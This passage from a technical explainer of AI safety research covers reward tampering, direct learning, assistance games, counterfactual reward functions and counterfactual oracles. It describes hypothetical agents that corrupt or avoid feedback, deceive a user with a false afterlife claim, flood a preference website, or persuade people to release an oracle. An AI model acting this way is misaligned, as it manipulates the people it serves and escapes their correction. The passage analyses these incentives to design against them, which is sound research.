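Its appendix considers modeling the sensor instead. If the designer specifies $B(r \mid s, \check{r})$, the probability of each report given the state and the inner reward, the agent can infer that a stuck sensor's reports are not evidence about the inner reward. In the chess example, the report of 1 then leaves the probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3, and losing is again worth −1/3, even though no rule has excluded any action. Everitt and Hutter thought this would probably solve the problem directly, but they feared that in most settings nobody could write the distribution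 down. Direct learning uses this approach anyway, so it faces the same difficulty of specifying a likelihood that covers corrupted evidence.

### Evidence other than rewards

The evidence in this reasoning does not have to be a number. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from what an expert does. To fit it into their framework, Everitt and Hutter replace the reward $r$ with the expert's action, and $C(r \mid s, u)$ with the probability that someone with utility function $u$ would take that action. If the expert instead tells the agent what to do, the probability of each recommendation replaces $C(r \mid s, u)$.

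In both cases the agent learns by observing the expert. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now often called the assistance game, which makes the expert a participant. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes it as a generalisation of inverse reinforcement learning in which the expert and the agent act at the same time in the same environment.

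The game has two players, a person $H$ and a machine $M$, and a single reward function. It consists of

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^M)$
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^M; \theta)$ with a parameter $\theta$
- a prior probability distribution over the first state and $\theta$
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

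The person knows $\theta$ and the machine does not. Both see the states and each other's actions, and both want to maximise the same sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^M_t; \theta)\right]$$

The machine never observes these rewards, so it has no signal to tamper with. It can infer $\theta$ only from the person's behaviour.

The shared goal also changes how the person should behave, because doing a task well may be a poor way to teach it. In the world of rocks and diamonds, a user might carry a single rock out of the goal area, even though moving a diamond would gain just as much, because this shows the machine what to do with all the other rocks. Each player's best strategy depends on how the other interprets it, which is one reason these games take a lot of computation to solve.

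If the person's strategy is fixed, the machine faces an ordinary decision problem with one unknown, $\theta$. The strategy determines the likelihood, which is the probability of each of the person's actions given each value of $\theta$. Direct learning is this decision problem, the machine's half of the game. In Everitt and Hutter's diagrams, the user is a source of data and makes no strategic decisions.

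In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel, Russell and Dragan, now with Smitha Milli, applied the same thinking to the reward function that a designer writes. They called the method inverse reward design. *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions it as a way to build agents that do not take their reward functions too literally. The written function is evidence about the intended one, and how good the evidence is depends on where the designer tested it. The likelihood is

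$$P(\theta_{\text{written}} \mid \theta_*, E) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V_E(\theta_{\text{written}}; \theta_*)\big)$$

where $E$ is the test environment and $V_E$ is the intended reward that an agent would earn in $E$ by optimising the written function. The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably the designer picks a function that works well there.

Suppose the designer tests the program on a grid with one diamond and no rocks, and writes +1 for both kinds of object. Let $\beta = 2$, and let the prior give +1 and −1 equal probability for each kind. If diamonds are really worth +1, then writing +1 earns 1 in the test and writing −1 earns 0, so the designer writes +1 with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. If diamonds are really worth −1, the probability is about 0.12. The agent is therefore 88% confident that the user wants diamonds. For rocks it remains at 50%, because in a grid without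 rocks both values lead to the same behaviour. An agent that took the written reward literally would collect every rock it met later.

In the inverse reward design paper, the overlooked object is lava, which is absent from the maps where the designer tested the reward. The agent avoids the lava because its planner is risk-averse and gives weight to the unfavourable candidate reward functions. Direct learning does not include this risk aversion. Its agent maximises the expected reward, so it has no special reason to avoid an object whose average value is zero.

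Everitt's 2018 doctoral thesis contributed a version called the integrated Bayesian reward predictor, which Everitt and Hutter class as direct learning, along with the assistance game. Many systems train a separate reward predictor that converts feedback into a reward function and passes it to a planner. In Everitt's version, the model that predicts the next state also infers the intended reward, so the agent can consider how feedback arose before relying on it.

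### The algorithm

The 2021 version of the paper on reward tampering gives the procedure as Algorithm 4. Here $h_t$ is the record of states, user-provided data and actions up to step $t$, and $h_m$ is a complete record, part of which the agent has only imagined. The designer supplies a prior $P(\theta_*)$ over the intended parameters and a model that gives the probability of any sequence of states and data for each $\theta_*$. At step $t$ the agent proceeds as follows.

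1. For any complete record, it computes the posterior by Bayes' rule:
$$P(\theta_* \mid h_m) \propto P(\theta_*)\, P(s_{1:m}, d_{1:m} \mid \theta_*, a_{1:m-1})$$
2. It scores each state $s_i$ in that record with the reward it would then expect the user to assign:
$$U(s_i \mid h_m) = \sum_{\theta_*} P(\theta_* \mid h_m)\, R(s_i; \theta_*)$$
3. For every possible policy $\pi$, it averages the total score over the futures to which the policy may lead:
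$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} U(S_i \mid H_m) \;\middle|\; h_t, \pi\right]$$
4. It takes the action that the best policy recommends now, and starts again at the next step with whatever new data have arrived.

The $H_m$ is capitalized because the record is still uncertain when the agent plans. Each future the agent imagines has its own data, and hence its own posterior. The agent scores every state in that future using the complete record, including data that arrive after the state. For example, a diamond delivered on Monday counts as a mistake in futures where the user explains on Tuesday that diamonds were unwelcome.

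The agent interprets data by the rule it has now. Suppose it could install software that made its later self understand every "no" as "yes". When planning, it would predict the behaviour this software would cause but score that behaviour with its present model, in which "no" means no, so it would expect the change to do harm. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider it safe to implement direct learning as a standard reinforcement learner whose reward function comes from predicted future data, as long as the agent's present procedure interprets those data.

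### Why the agent cannot plan with its present best guess

Everitt and Hutter warn that simplifying the procedure can produce a different agent. In the simplified version, the agent computes its expected reward function from the data received so far and scores all imagined futures with it. This agent still learns, because it updates the estimate whenever new data comes in.

Suppose the agent can bring a single rock to the goal area, and believes there is a 0.6 probability that the user values the rock at +1 and a 0.4 probability that the user values it at −1. The rock's expected value is then $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The agent can ask the user first, without penalty, and will get a truthful answer.

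| How the agent judges its plans | Value without asking | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Present guess, assuming that it will go on acting on this guess | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Present guess, foreseeing that the answer will change its behaviour | 0.2 | 0.12 |

The direct learner brings the rock only if the user answers yes, which happens with probability 0.6 and means the rock is worth 1. An agent that expects to go on acting on its present guess has no reason to ask, because it predicts that it will bring the rock whatever the user answers. It has become a current-reward optimiser, which accepts new information when it arrives but doesn't look for it. If the agent does foresee the effect of the answer, it would rather avoid the user. It predicts that after asking it will bring the rock only 60% of the time, and it values the rock at 0.2 whatever the answer,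 so asking gives an expected value of 0.12 instead of 0.2.

The 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning had already described the last case. An agent whose utility function changes at each time step has a reason to keep its later selves from learning and, in the extreme, to remove its own ability to learn.

To see where the simplification goes wrong, let $x$ be 1 if the rock ends up in the goal area and 0 otherwise, and let $\theta$ be its value to the user. The expected reward is

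$$\mathbb{E}[\theta x] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]\,\mathbb{E}[x] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta, x)$$

Scoring with the current guess keeps only the first term, which is $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ when the agent asks and obeys. The remaining 0.48 is the covariance, which measures how well the agent's behaviour matches what the user wants. Asking is useful only because it raises this term. A programmer may use a faster method than Algorithm 4, such as drawing possible values of $\theta_*$ and simulating the user's answers for each, as long as it preserves the connection between the answers and the intended reward.

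### What the agent can gain from the data

The agent cannot, by definition, change the intended parameters $\Theta^R_*$. This is of little help in a real system, where the agent may still be able to influence the ratings, answers and instructions from which it learns. Everitt and Hutter derive a more useful result, about the user-provided data $D_t$, from three assumptions.

The data must be private to the agent, meaning that they affect the world only through the agent's actions. A rating sent only to the agent meets this condition, but a demonstration in which the user carries a diamond to the goal area does not, because it also moves the diamond. The assistance game allows evidence that directly changes the world in this way, so the result does not automatically apply to it.

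The intended reward must depend on states and not on the data. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, and a message that all is well has no value in itself.

Finally, the data must contain no information about how the world works. The user can say "I don't want rocks" but not "the left-hand door is locked", which would help the agent even if it already knew everything the user wanted. When one of these assumptions fails, the agent may have other reasons to influence what the user tells it.

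Under the first two assumptions no arrow runs from $D_t$ to a later state or to a reward. The only arrows out of $D_t$ are the information links to the agent's own actions, so every route by which an early action can affect the reward through the data looks like this one:

$$A_1 \rightarrow D_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R_3$$

Because the route passes through the later action $A_2$, the second reading rule implies that the agent can only have an incentive to make the data more informative. The data can only be informative about $\Theta^R_*$, since the agent already observes the states and knows its own actions, and the third assumption rules out the world's dynamics. Under the three assumptions, therefore, the only instrumental goal that a direct learner may have for user-provided data is to make them more informative of the intended reward function (Claim 8 of the 2021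 version).

The 2019 version stated more simply that such agents have no incentive to tamper with feedback. It already distinguished wanting better information from tampering, but it did not list the assumptions.

Better information can never hurt a direct learner if it is free. I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for any agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule:

$$\mathbb{E}_D\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid D, a]\right] \;\geq\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$$

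The agent can ignore the data $D$ and take the action it would have taken without it, so the left-hand side cannot be smaller. It is strictly larger if there is some chance that the data will improve the agent's decision.

Falsifying the data has no such benefit. Altering a signal cannot add information about its source, a principle called the data processing inequality. Everitt and Hutter cited it in 2016 as a reason for a value learner to leave its sensors alone. A direct learner that rewrote the user's ratings before reading them would learn at most as much as it would from the originals. It might still repair a broken microphone or ask a clearer question. It might also press the user for answers, since Claim 8 does not restrict how the agent gets its information.

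The 2019 version illustrates the difference with two imagined cases. In one, an AI that governs a city learns what the residents want from preferences they submit on a website, and discovers that it can submit as many as it likes itself. In the other, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy a luxurious afterlife, then asks what the user would like. A system that takes all feedback at face value benefits from both tricks. To a direct learner with a correct likelihood, its own submissions on the website are equally probable whatever the residents want, so they carry no information. The robot's claim about the afterlife makes nearly every user likely to answer "rocks", so the robot would learn more by asking without making the claim.

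### The expert and the fool

Another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid makes the comparison exact. Before the episode starts, diamonds and rocks are each randomly and independently assigned a value of +1 or −1 to the user. The agent can visit only one of two people: an expert, who tells the truth about both values, or a fool, who approves of both objects whatever their value. To keep the arithmetic short, the grid has one diamond and one rock, and there is no penalty for walking.

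An agent that predicts the answers correctly but takes all feedback at face value will visit the fool and bring in both objects. The expert will approve of each object with probability ½, and the agent will bring in whatever the expert approves of, so it expects a reward of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$ from visiting the expert. The fool is certain to approve of both objects, so the agent expects a reward of 2 from visiting the fool.

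| Intended value of diamond, rock | True reward after asking the expert | True reward after asking the fool and believing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |

The agent expects 2 but earns 0 on average. It makes the same mistake as the chess player with the stuck sensor. It knows the answer in advance but treats that answer as if it could have been different.

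A direct learner that knows how the fool answers assigns "both are good" a probability of 1 in all four cases. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability of ¼ by the same factor, so the posterior equals the prior. Each object is still worth 0 on average, so a visit to the fool is worth 0. After the expert's answer, only one of the four cases remains, and the agent can bring in exactly what the user wants, for an expected reward of 1. The agent therefore visits the expert, and the reward it expects matches what it will earn on average. This result depends on a likelihood that differs between the two advisers.

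Most real sources fall between the expert and the fool. Suppose an adviser tells the truth about each object with probability $p$, independently for the two objects, and otherwise calls it good. The agent hears "good" about an object with probability $1 - p/2$. By Bayes' rule, an object called good is good with probability $1/(2-p)$, so it is worth $p/(2-p)$ on average. Multiplying this value by the probability of hearing "good" gives $p/2$ per object, or $p$ for both. An agent that believes everything the adviser says expects $2 - p$.

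The direct learner therefore prefers honest advisers and would gain from making a flatterer more honest, while the credulous agent would gain from corrupting an honest adviser. At $p = 1$ both expect 1, so their expectations are identical as long as the expert is the only adviser.

A standard agent may also tamper when it has already been told what the user wants. In the numerical example of the 2019 version, the user wants either rocks or diamonds, and the expert has truthfully told the agent that it is diamonds. The agent has two actions left. A search for a diamond succeeds with probability ¼, whereas the agent can always get a rock, and the fool in this variant always says "rock". A standard agent, whose reward follows the latest feedback, expects 0.5 from searching twice and 1 from visiting the fool and then picking up a rock. It therefore visits the fool, replacing correct feedback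 with feedback that is easier to satisfy. A direct learner is already certain from the expert's answer that the user wants diamonds. The fool's reply wouldn't change its posterior and a rock would be worth 0, so it spends both actions searching for diamonds.

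## Counterfactual reward functions: what the user would have asked for

Suppose a new agent must maximise the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago. If it follows this instruction properly, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because the function has already been written and the agent can only find out what it is. If the agent must instead maximise the reward function that the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write one that is easy to satisfy and put it in the envelope itself. Armstrong and colleagues prevent this by having the agent maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own reward function, but it learns nothing from that about what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

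In 2014, Nick Bostrom proposed a version that uses a past message. As Everitt and Hutter describe it, people write down their values, put them in an envelope and hide it, and the agent uses whatever evidence it can find to infer what they wrote. This only works if someone has already written the message, whereas the counterfactual version can also use instructions that the user has not given yet and may never give.

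A fixed safe policy, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, defines the counterfactual. In the envelope example, this policy is to do nothing. The design assumes that someone can choose a suitable safe policy and that the agent can estimate its consequences, both of which are hard problems.

### Making any learning process uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues turn the envelope example into a general construction. It starts from any learning process $\rho$, which may be riggable, and a fixed policy. In each environment $\mu$, the fixed policy leads to various complete histories $h'_n$, and $\rho$ assigns probabilities to reward functions after each of them. Averaging over these histories gives

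$$P(R \mid \eta_{\text{safe}}, \mu) = \sum_{h'_n} P(h'_n \mid \pi_{\text{safe}}, \mu)\, P(R \mid h'_n, \rho)$$

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the fixed policy, not on the agent's actual behaviour. Weighting the environments by the agent's current beliefs then gives an uninfluenceable process, with $\eta_{\text{safe}}$ in the role of $\eta$. The actual history $h_n$ matters only as evidence about $\mu$.

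If the safe policy for the child choosing between banking and medicine is to ask the mother, then the right career is banking in $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ and medicine in the other two environments. The child can still ask the father, but his answer is now only evidence of what the mother would say. That evidence is conclusive if the child knows that the parents agree, and uninformative if their answers are independent. Previously there was no fact about the right career in $\mu_{BD}$. The construction supplies one by stipulation, since a safe policy of asking the father would have made medicine the right career there.

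The construction also removes the chess player's reason to press the switch that exchanges its two reward functions, provided the safe policy does not press it. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white, and it would have had the reward function $R_{\text{white}}$ if the switch had not been pressed. It therefore tries to win with white whether or not it has pressed the switch.

This result depends on how the designer describes the coin. If the designer specifies a single environment in which the coin lands heads half the time, the safe policy leads to $R_{\text{white}}$ and $R_{\text{black}}$ with probability ½ each. No observation can change this, because the agent already knows which environment it is in. Since $R_{\text{black}} = 1 - R_{\text{white}}$, the average is ½ however the game ends, and the agent has no reason to prefer winning or losing. If the designer instead specifies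 two environments, one for each result of the toss, the agent learns from the toss which environment it is in and plays to win. Both descriptions predict the same observations, but if a chance event should turn out the same way in the actual and the hypothetical case, the designer has to specify a separate environment for each outcome.

Armstrong and colleagues also give a purely algebraic way to make a process unriggable, by adding a correction to the reward function after each action so that the average stays constant. Suppose that action $a$ always leads to reward function $R$, while action $a'$ leads to $R$ or $R'$ with equal probability. If $a$ is the default action, the corrected process still gives $R$ after $a$. After $a'$, it gives $\tfrac32 R - \tfrac12 R'$ where the original process gave $R$, and $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'$ where it gave $R'$. These average to $R$, but $\tfrac32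 R - \tfrac12 R'$ rewards the agent for doing badly by $R'$, which the user never asked for. The counterfactual construction gives $R$ in every case, because the default action would have led to $R$.

### The twin network

Everitt and Hutter reach the same design through their diagrams. The agent's actions can affect the reward through the state or through the user-provided data, and the design aims to keep the first route and close the second. The 2019 version separates the two using a technique from mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how much of an effect travels along each route. Judea Pearl's *natural direct effect* measures an action's effect when the variable on the unwanted route keeps the value it would have had under a reference action. In the counterfactual design, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ supplies the reference actions.

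To represent this, Everitt and Hutter use a twin network, a type of diagram that they take from a 1994 paper by Balke and Pearl. It draws most of the world twice. In the actual half, the agent's own policy chooses the actions. In the counterfactual half, whose variables carry a tilde, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ chooses them. The two halves share the first state and the intended parameters $\Theta^R_*$, which do not depend on what the agent does. Each reward combines an actual state with counterfactual parameters:

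$$A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow R_2 \leftarrow \tilde{\Theta}^R_2 \leftarrow \tilde{A}_1$$

No arrow leads from the actual half to the counterfactual half, so the agent cannot change the function that scores its behaviour. It can still learn about that function because the intended parameters affect both copies of the implemented reward function:

$$\Theta^R_2 \leftarrow \Theta^R_* \rightarrow \tilde{\Theta}^R_2$$

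When the user corrects the reward function in the actual world, the correction is evidence of what the user wants, and therefore of what the user would have done under the safe policy.

### The algorithm

The 2021 version gives the procedure as Algorithm 5. The designer supplies a prior $P(\theta_*)$ over the intended parameters, a safe policy, and a model that predicts states and implemented reward functions for each $\theta_*$ and each policy. At step $t$, the agent evaluates every possible policy $\pi$ as follows.

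1. It predicts the actual future by drawing states, actions and implemented reward functions up to step $m$, given the record so far and the policy $\pi$.
2. It infers the hidden facts. It adds the imagined future to the real past, computes a posterior over $\theta_*$ by Bayes' rule, and draws a value $\hat\theta_*$ from it.
3. It returns to the first state $s_1$ and simulates what would have happened under the safe policy if $\hat\theta_*$ were the intended parameters. This yields a series of counterfactual reward functions, $\tilde\Theta^R_1, \dots, \tilde\Theta^R_m$.
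4. It scores the actual states from step 1 with the counterfactual reward functions from step 3:
$$V^\pi = \sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i; \tilde{\Theta}^R_i)$$

A single draw gives a noisy estimate, so averaging many draws is better. The agent then takes the best policy's action and repeats the procedure at the next step.

In a variant of the grid, the user is equally likely to value rocks at +1 or −1. The agent has time to deliver one rock, and only the final state counts. Under the safe policy, the agent walks to the user and stays there, and the user sets the rock parameter to its intended value.

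- If the agent delivers the rock without asking, the simulated user welcomes it in half the draws and objects in the other half, so the policy is worth 0.
- If the agent first steps on the parameter tile to set the implemented value to +1, the observed reward is certain to be 1. But stepping on the tile has the same effect whatever the user wants, so it does not change the posterior, and the policy is still worth 0.
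- If the agent visits the user and delivers the rock only when it is welcome, the visit tells it what the user would have done under the safe policy, and the policy is worth ½.

The agent therefore visits the user and leaves the tile alone, as would a direct learner with the same beliefs. Direct learning scores states by the intended reward function $\theta_*$ itself, whereas Algorithm 5 uses a guess about $\theta_*$ to predict what the user would have implemented. As with the chess player's coin, any other chance event in the simulated run is drawn afresh unless the designer includes it among the hidden facts.

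Because $\tilde\Theta^R_i$ is indexed by time, a reward function the user has not yet corrected can score the agent's early states. In the 2021 grid, the implemented reward function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds until the user corrects it. If the safe policy took three steps to reach the user, this faulty function would also score the agent's actual states during those steps. The 2019 version avoids this by inferring one reward function from all the counterfactual feedback and applying it to every state.

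In the 2019 version, the agent simulates the feedback and passes it to a naive reward model, which takes all feedback at face value. Everitt and Hutter consider this acceptable because the feedback comes from a safe policy that has not manipulated anyone. In their example of the map with an expert and a fool, the safe policy stays in the left half, where only the expert lives. An agent that has explored the map knows what both advisers say, but it uses only the expert's answers because it knows it would never have met the fool under the safe policy. The counterfactual agent only needs to know where the fool is, whereas a direct learner has to know that the fool's approval is uninformative. However, whoever wrote the safe policy had to keep it in the left half.

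### What the agent can gain from the implemented reward function

The diagram also shows what reason the agent may still have to influence the *actual* implemented reward function $\Theta^R_t$, which no longer scores anything. Everitt and Hutter carry over the three assumptions from direct learning, with the implemented reward function in place of the user-provided data. No arrow then runs from $\Theta^R_2$ to a later state or to a reward. The agent can still observe $\Theta^R_2$ before it acts, which leaves routes of this kind:

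$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta^R_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R_3$$

Even if $\Theta^R_2$ influences $\Theta^R_3$, $\Theta^R_3$ can affect the reward only through a later action. As with direct learning, the implemented reward function is therefore useful to the agent only as a source of information. The only unknown that still matters to the agent's reward is the counterfactual reward function, so the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative of the counterfactual one (Claim 9).

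For direct learning, the corresponding claim concerns information about the *intended* reward function, which can differ from the counterfactual one. Suppose that under the safe policy the user would have asked for rocks by mistake and would never have noticed. A counterfactual agent that predicts this correctly will collect rocks, even if it also knows that the user does not want them.

### Testing the design on the parent example

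Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a 4×3 grid based on the child's choice of career. The agent starts with the father one square west and the mother two squares east. A pile of money lies directly north of the agent and a stethoscope directly south. Taking the money earns a reward of 10 under the banker reward function $R_B$, and taking the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward function $R_D$. Each move subtracts 0.1 under both. The episode ends when the agent takes either object, walks into a wall, or has made ten moves.

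The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it visits first. Until then, it scores its behaviour with an equal mixture of the two reward functions. The safe policy for the counterfactual agent is to move east three times, which takes it to the mother and then into the wall. The counterfactual agent's reward function is therefore the one the mother would name, and the researchers treated it as the correct one when judging both agents.

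Both agents learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the total reward to expect from each action in each state. There were 36 states, one for each combination of the twelve squares and three possible beliefs: certainty of $R_B$, certainty of $R_D$, or an even split. The agents took a random exploratory action 10% of the time, and the researchers repeated each set-up 1,000 times. The table shows the values of the best policies. The nominal reward is the value of the standard agent's behaviour according to its own learning process, and the true reward is its value according to the mother's answer.

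| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, nominal reward | Standard agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | Takes the money at once: 9.9 | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor", for certain | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 | Takes the money at once: 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Independent answers | Asks the mother and obeys: 5.0 | Asks the father and obeys: 5.2 | 2.45 |
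| The same answer from both, unknown in advance | Asks the father and obeys: 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys: 5.2 | 5.2 |

Under known disagreement, the standard agent knows in advance what the mother will say. It still has to walk to her and back, because $R_B$ becomes its reward function only when it hears her answer. The detour reduces reward by 0.4 under either reward function, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

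When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them. Asking the father would commit it to the doctor reward function $R_D$ and earn at most $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. If it stays ignorant and takes the money, it earns a nominal $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. But it knows that either parent would name $R_D$, under which this behaviour is worth −0.1.

When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then fetches the wrong object and gets a true reward of −0.3. Its average true reward is $\tfrac12 \cdot 5.2 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-0.3) = 2.45$. An agent that ignored both parents and took the money would do better, averaging $\tfrac12 \cdot 9.9 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-0.1) = 4.9$. Asking the mother raises this only to 5.0, a net gain of 0.1 after subtracting the penalty for the walk.

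The counterfactual agent could not have lost this comparison once it had learned its best policy, because the counterfactual process defined the correct answer. When the parents answer independently, the result depends on which parent is assumed to be right. If the father were right instead, the standard agent would earn a true reward of 5.2, and the agent that obeys the mother would earn only 2.25. The result with two parents who both say "doctor" is stronger evidence, because the standard agent does badly whichever parent is the authority. The needless detour is also stronger evidence, because it lowers the true reward by 0.4 whether the right career is banking or medicine.

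The experiments show that an agent can learn these pathological policies by ordinary trial and error, and that replacing the learning process removes them. They do not test whether an agent can work out what would have happened under a safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues built the belief changes into the states, so the agents only had to learn which actions earned reward.

### Oracles that predict an unread answer

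One related design occasionally makes the counterfactual situation actually happen. In this literature, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Its answers can still influence the world. For example, predicting that a company will do well can encourage people to invest in it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pessimistically assume that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward.

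Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, an erasure event $E$ occurs. An automatic system then hides the answer, waits for the true value $F$ to become known, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle receives zero and shuts down, and only then do people see the answer. If $I_E$ is 1 when the erasure occurs and 0 when it does not, the reward for the answer $o$ can be

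$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2$$

The expected squared error in the erased cases is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(F - o)^2 \mid E\right] = \operatorname{Var}(F \mid E) + \left(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\right)^2$$

The answer cannot affect the variance, because nobody reads it. The best answer is therefore $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ if the prediction remains secret. An answer that persuades people to release the oracle does not increase the oracle's reward, as long as the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic system.

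In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network with one hidden layer to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did see it, a company earned 70% of its unobserved profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company with an unobserved profit of 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raises the profit to 7.8. The network learned only from episodes in which its prediction was erased before anyone saw it, and its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the others. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would instead look for a self-fulfilling prediction. For this company, that is 10.5, because $0.7 \cdot 6 + 0.6 \cdot 10.5 = 10.5$.

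The design restricts what people can ask. The automatic system must be able to check the answer even though nobody has acted on it, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone will test the treatment after an erasure. Users must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

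*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the counterfactual oracle as a twin network. The oracle's reward depends entirely on the counterfactual world, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual one. This suits a system that only makes predictions. An agent with a counterfactual reward function has to act in the actual world, so its reward still depends on actual states, and only the function that scores them is counterfactual.

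*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasure events occur only in the model that the oracle plans with, so none need happen in reality. It also points out that an accurate prediction of what would happen if nobody read the oracle's answer may be exactly what users need. For example, someone who asks about future dangers hopes that people will act on the warning and prevent what it predicts.

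### Goals from before the start, or from an imagined person

Vanessa Kosoy's 2022 proposal PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", has the system infer the goals of agents that existed before it started, then help those it identifies as its users. The system can't change what they wanted before its first action, though it could still be wrong about which agents to help or what their goals were. PreDCA doesn't need a safe policy to define the target, but it treats wishes that the users form later only as evidence about their earlier goals.

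Indirect normativity, a term from Bostrom, means specifying an AI's goal by describing a process that would produce it. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) sets out a precise version in which the process is an imagined person's reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the first steps as making a mathematical model of one human brain and specifying an environment for it. The person reflects there at length, and the result is the utility function that the AI must maximise. The AI's actions have no causal effect on this process, which need never take place. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

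*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the proposal assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, and suggests that this choice may owe more to how programs work than to ethics. The AI may also influence the imagined person in a way that a causal diagram would not show. If that person tries to predict what the AI will do with the resulting utility function, the AI's way of making decisions may affect the person's conclusions. Preventing this would require a process in which those conclusions do not depend on predictions about the AI.

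The AI would also have to work out what the imagined person would conclude. A commenter on *My plan for solving value loading is* doubts that anyone could compute the outcome of such long deliberation exactly, and says it is hard to specify what would count as a valid approximation.

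## Specifying the prior and the model of the user

A direct learner can test most of its beliefs. For example, it can push a rock to check whether it slides. It cannot directly check a belief that the user values rocks at +1, because it can observe what the user says and does but never the value itself. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the agent cannot learn the likelihood from data within the model, so the designer has to supply both the likelihood and the prior.

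Suppose an adviser calls 75% of all objects good. At least three accounts of the adviser fit this observation.

| How the adviser answers | Objects that are really good | Objects called good | Average value of an object called good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 75% | 75% | 1 |
| Tells the truth half the time, otherwise says "good" | 50% | 75% | ⅓ |
| Always says the opposite of the truth | 25% | 75% | −1 |

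If the objects are independent of one another, the three accounts predict the same answers, so further answers would not make any of them more probable. But the agent should collect the approved objects if the adviser is truthful and avoid them if the adviser always says the opposite of the truth. A second adviser helps only if the agent already knows something about how that adviser answers.

Designers can look for information outside the model, for instance by studying how people behave when their goals are known. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour and the reward function in two separate steps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that they met significant practical difficulties.

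An agent can recover from an error in the prior more easily than from one in the likelihood, provided the prior doesn't rule out the truth. Suppose the agent starts out 99.9% sure that rocks are unwelcome, and each "yes" from the user is 7.4 times as probable if they are welcome. After four independent yeses in a row, the agent will think rocks are probably welcome. But if the prior covers only the values of rocks and diamonds, and the user also cares about a vase that stands in the way, no amount of data will teach the agent about the vase. More data doesn't correct an error in the likelihood in the same way, because the agent uses the likelihood to interpret that data.

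### The Boltzmann-rational user

The usual choice of likelihood treats the user as noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. The user can take any action, but takes better ones more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta)\big)}$$

Here $Q(s, a; \theta)$ is the total reward the user can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if $\theta$ gives the intended parameters. The parameter $\beta$ expresses how reliably the user chooses well, as in inverse reward design, whose likelihood has the same form. At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfect rationality.

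Suppose the agent asks whether to deliver a rock, which is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the user. Answering "yes" is worth as much as the rock, and "no" is worth 0. With $\beta = 2$, the user says "yes" with probability about 0.88 if the rock is worth +1 and about 0.12 if it is worth −1. After one "yes", the agent is 88% sure that the user wants the rock.

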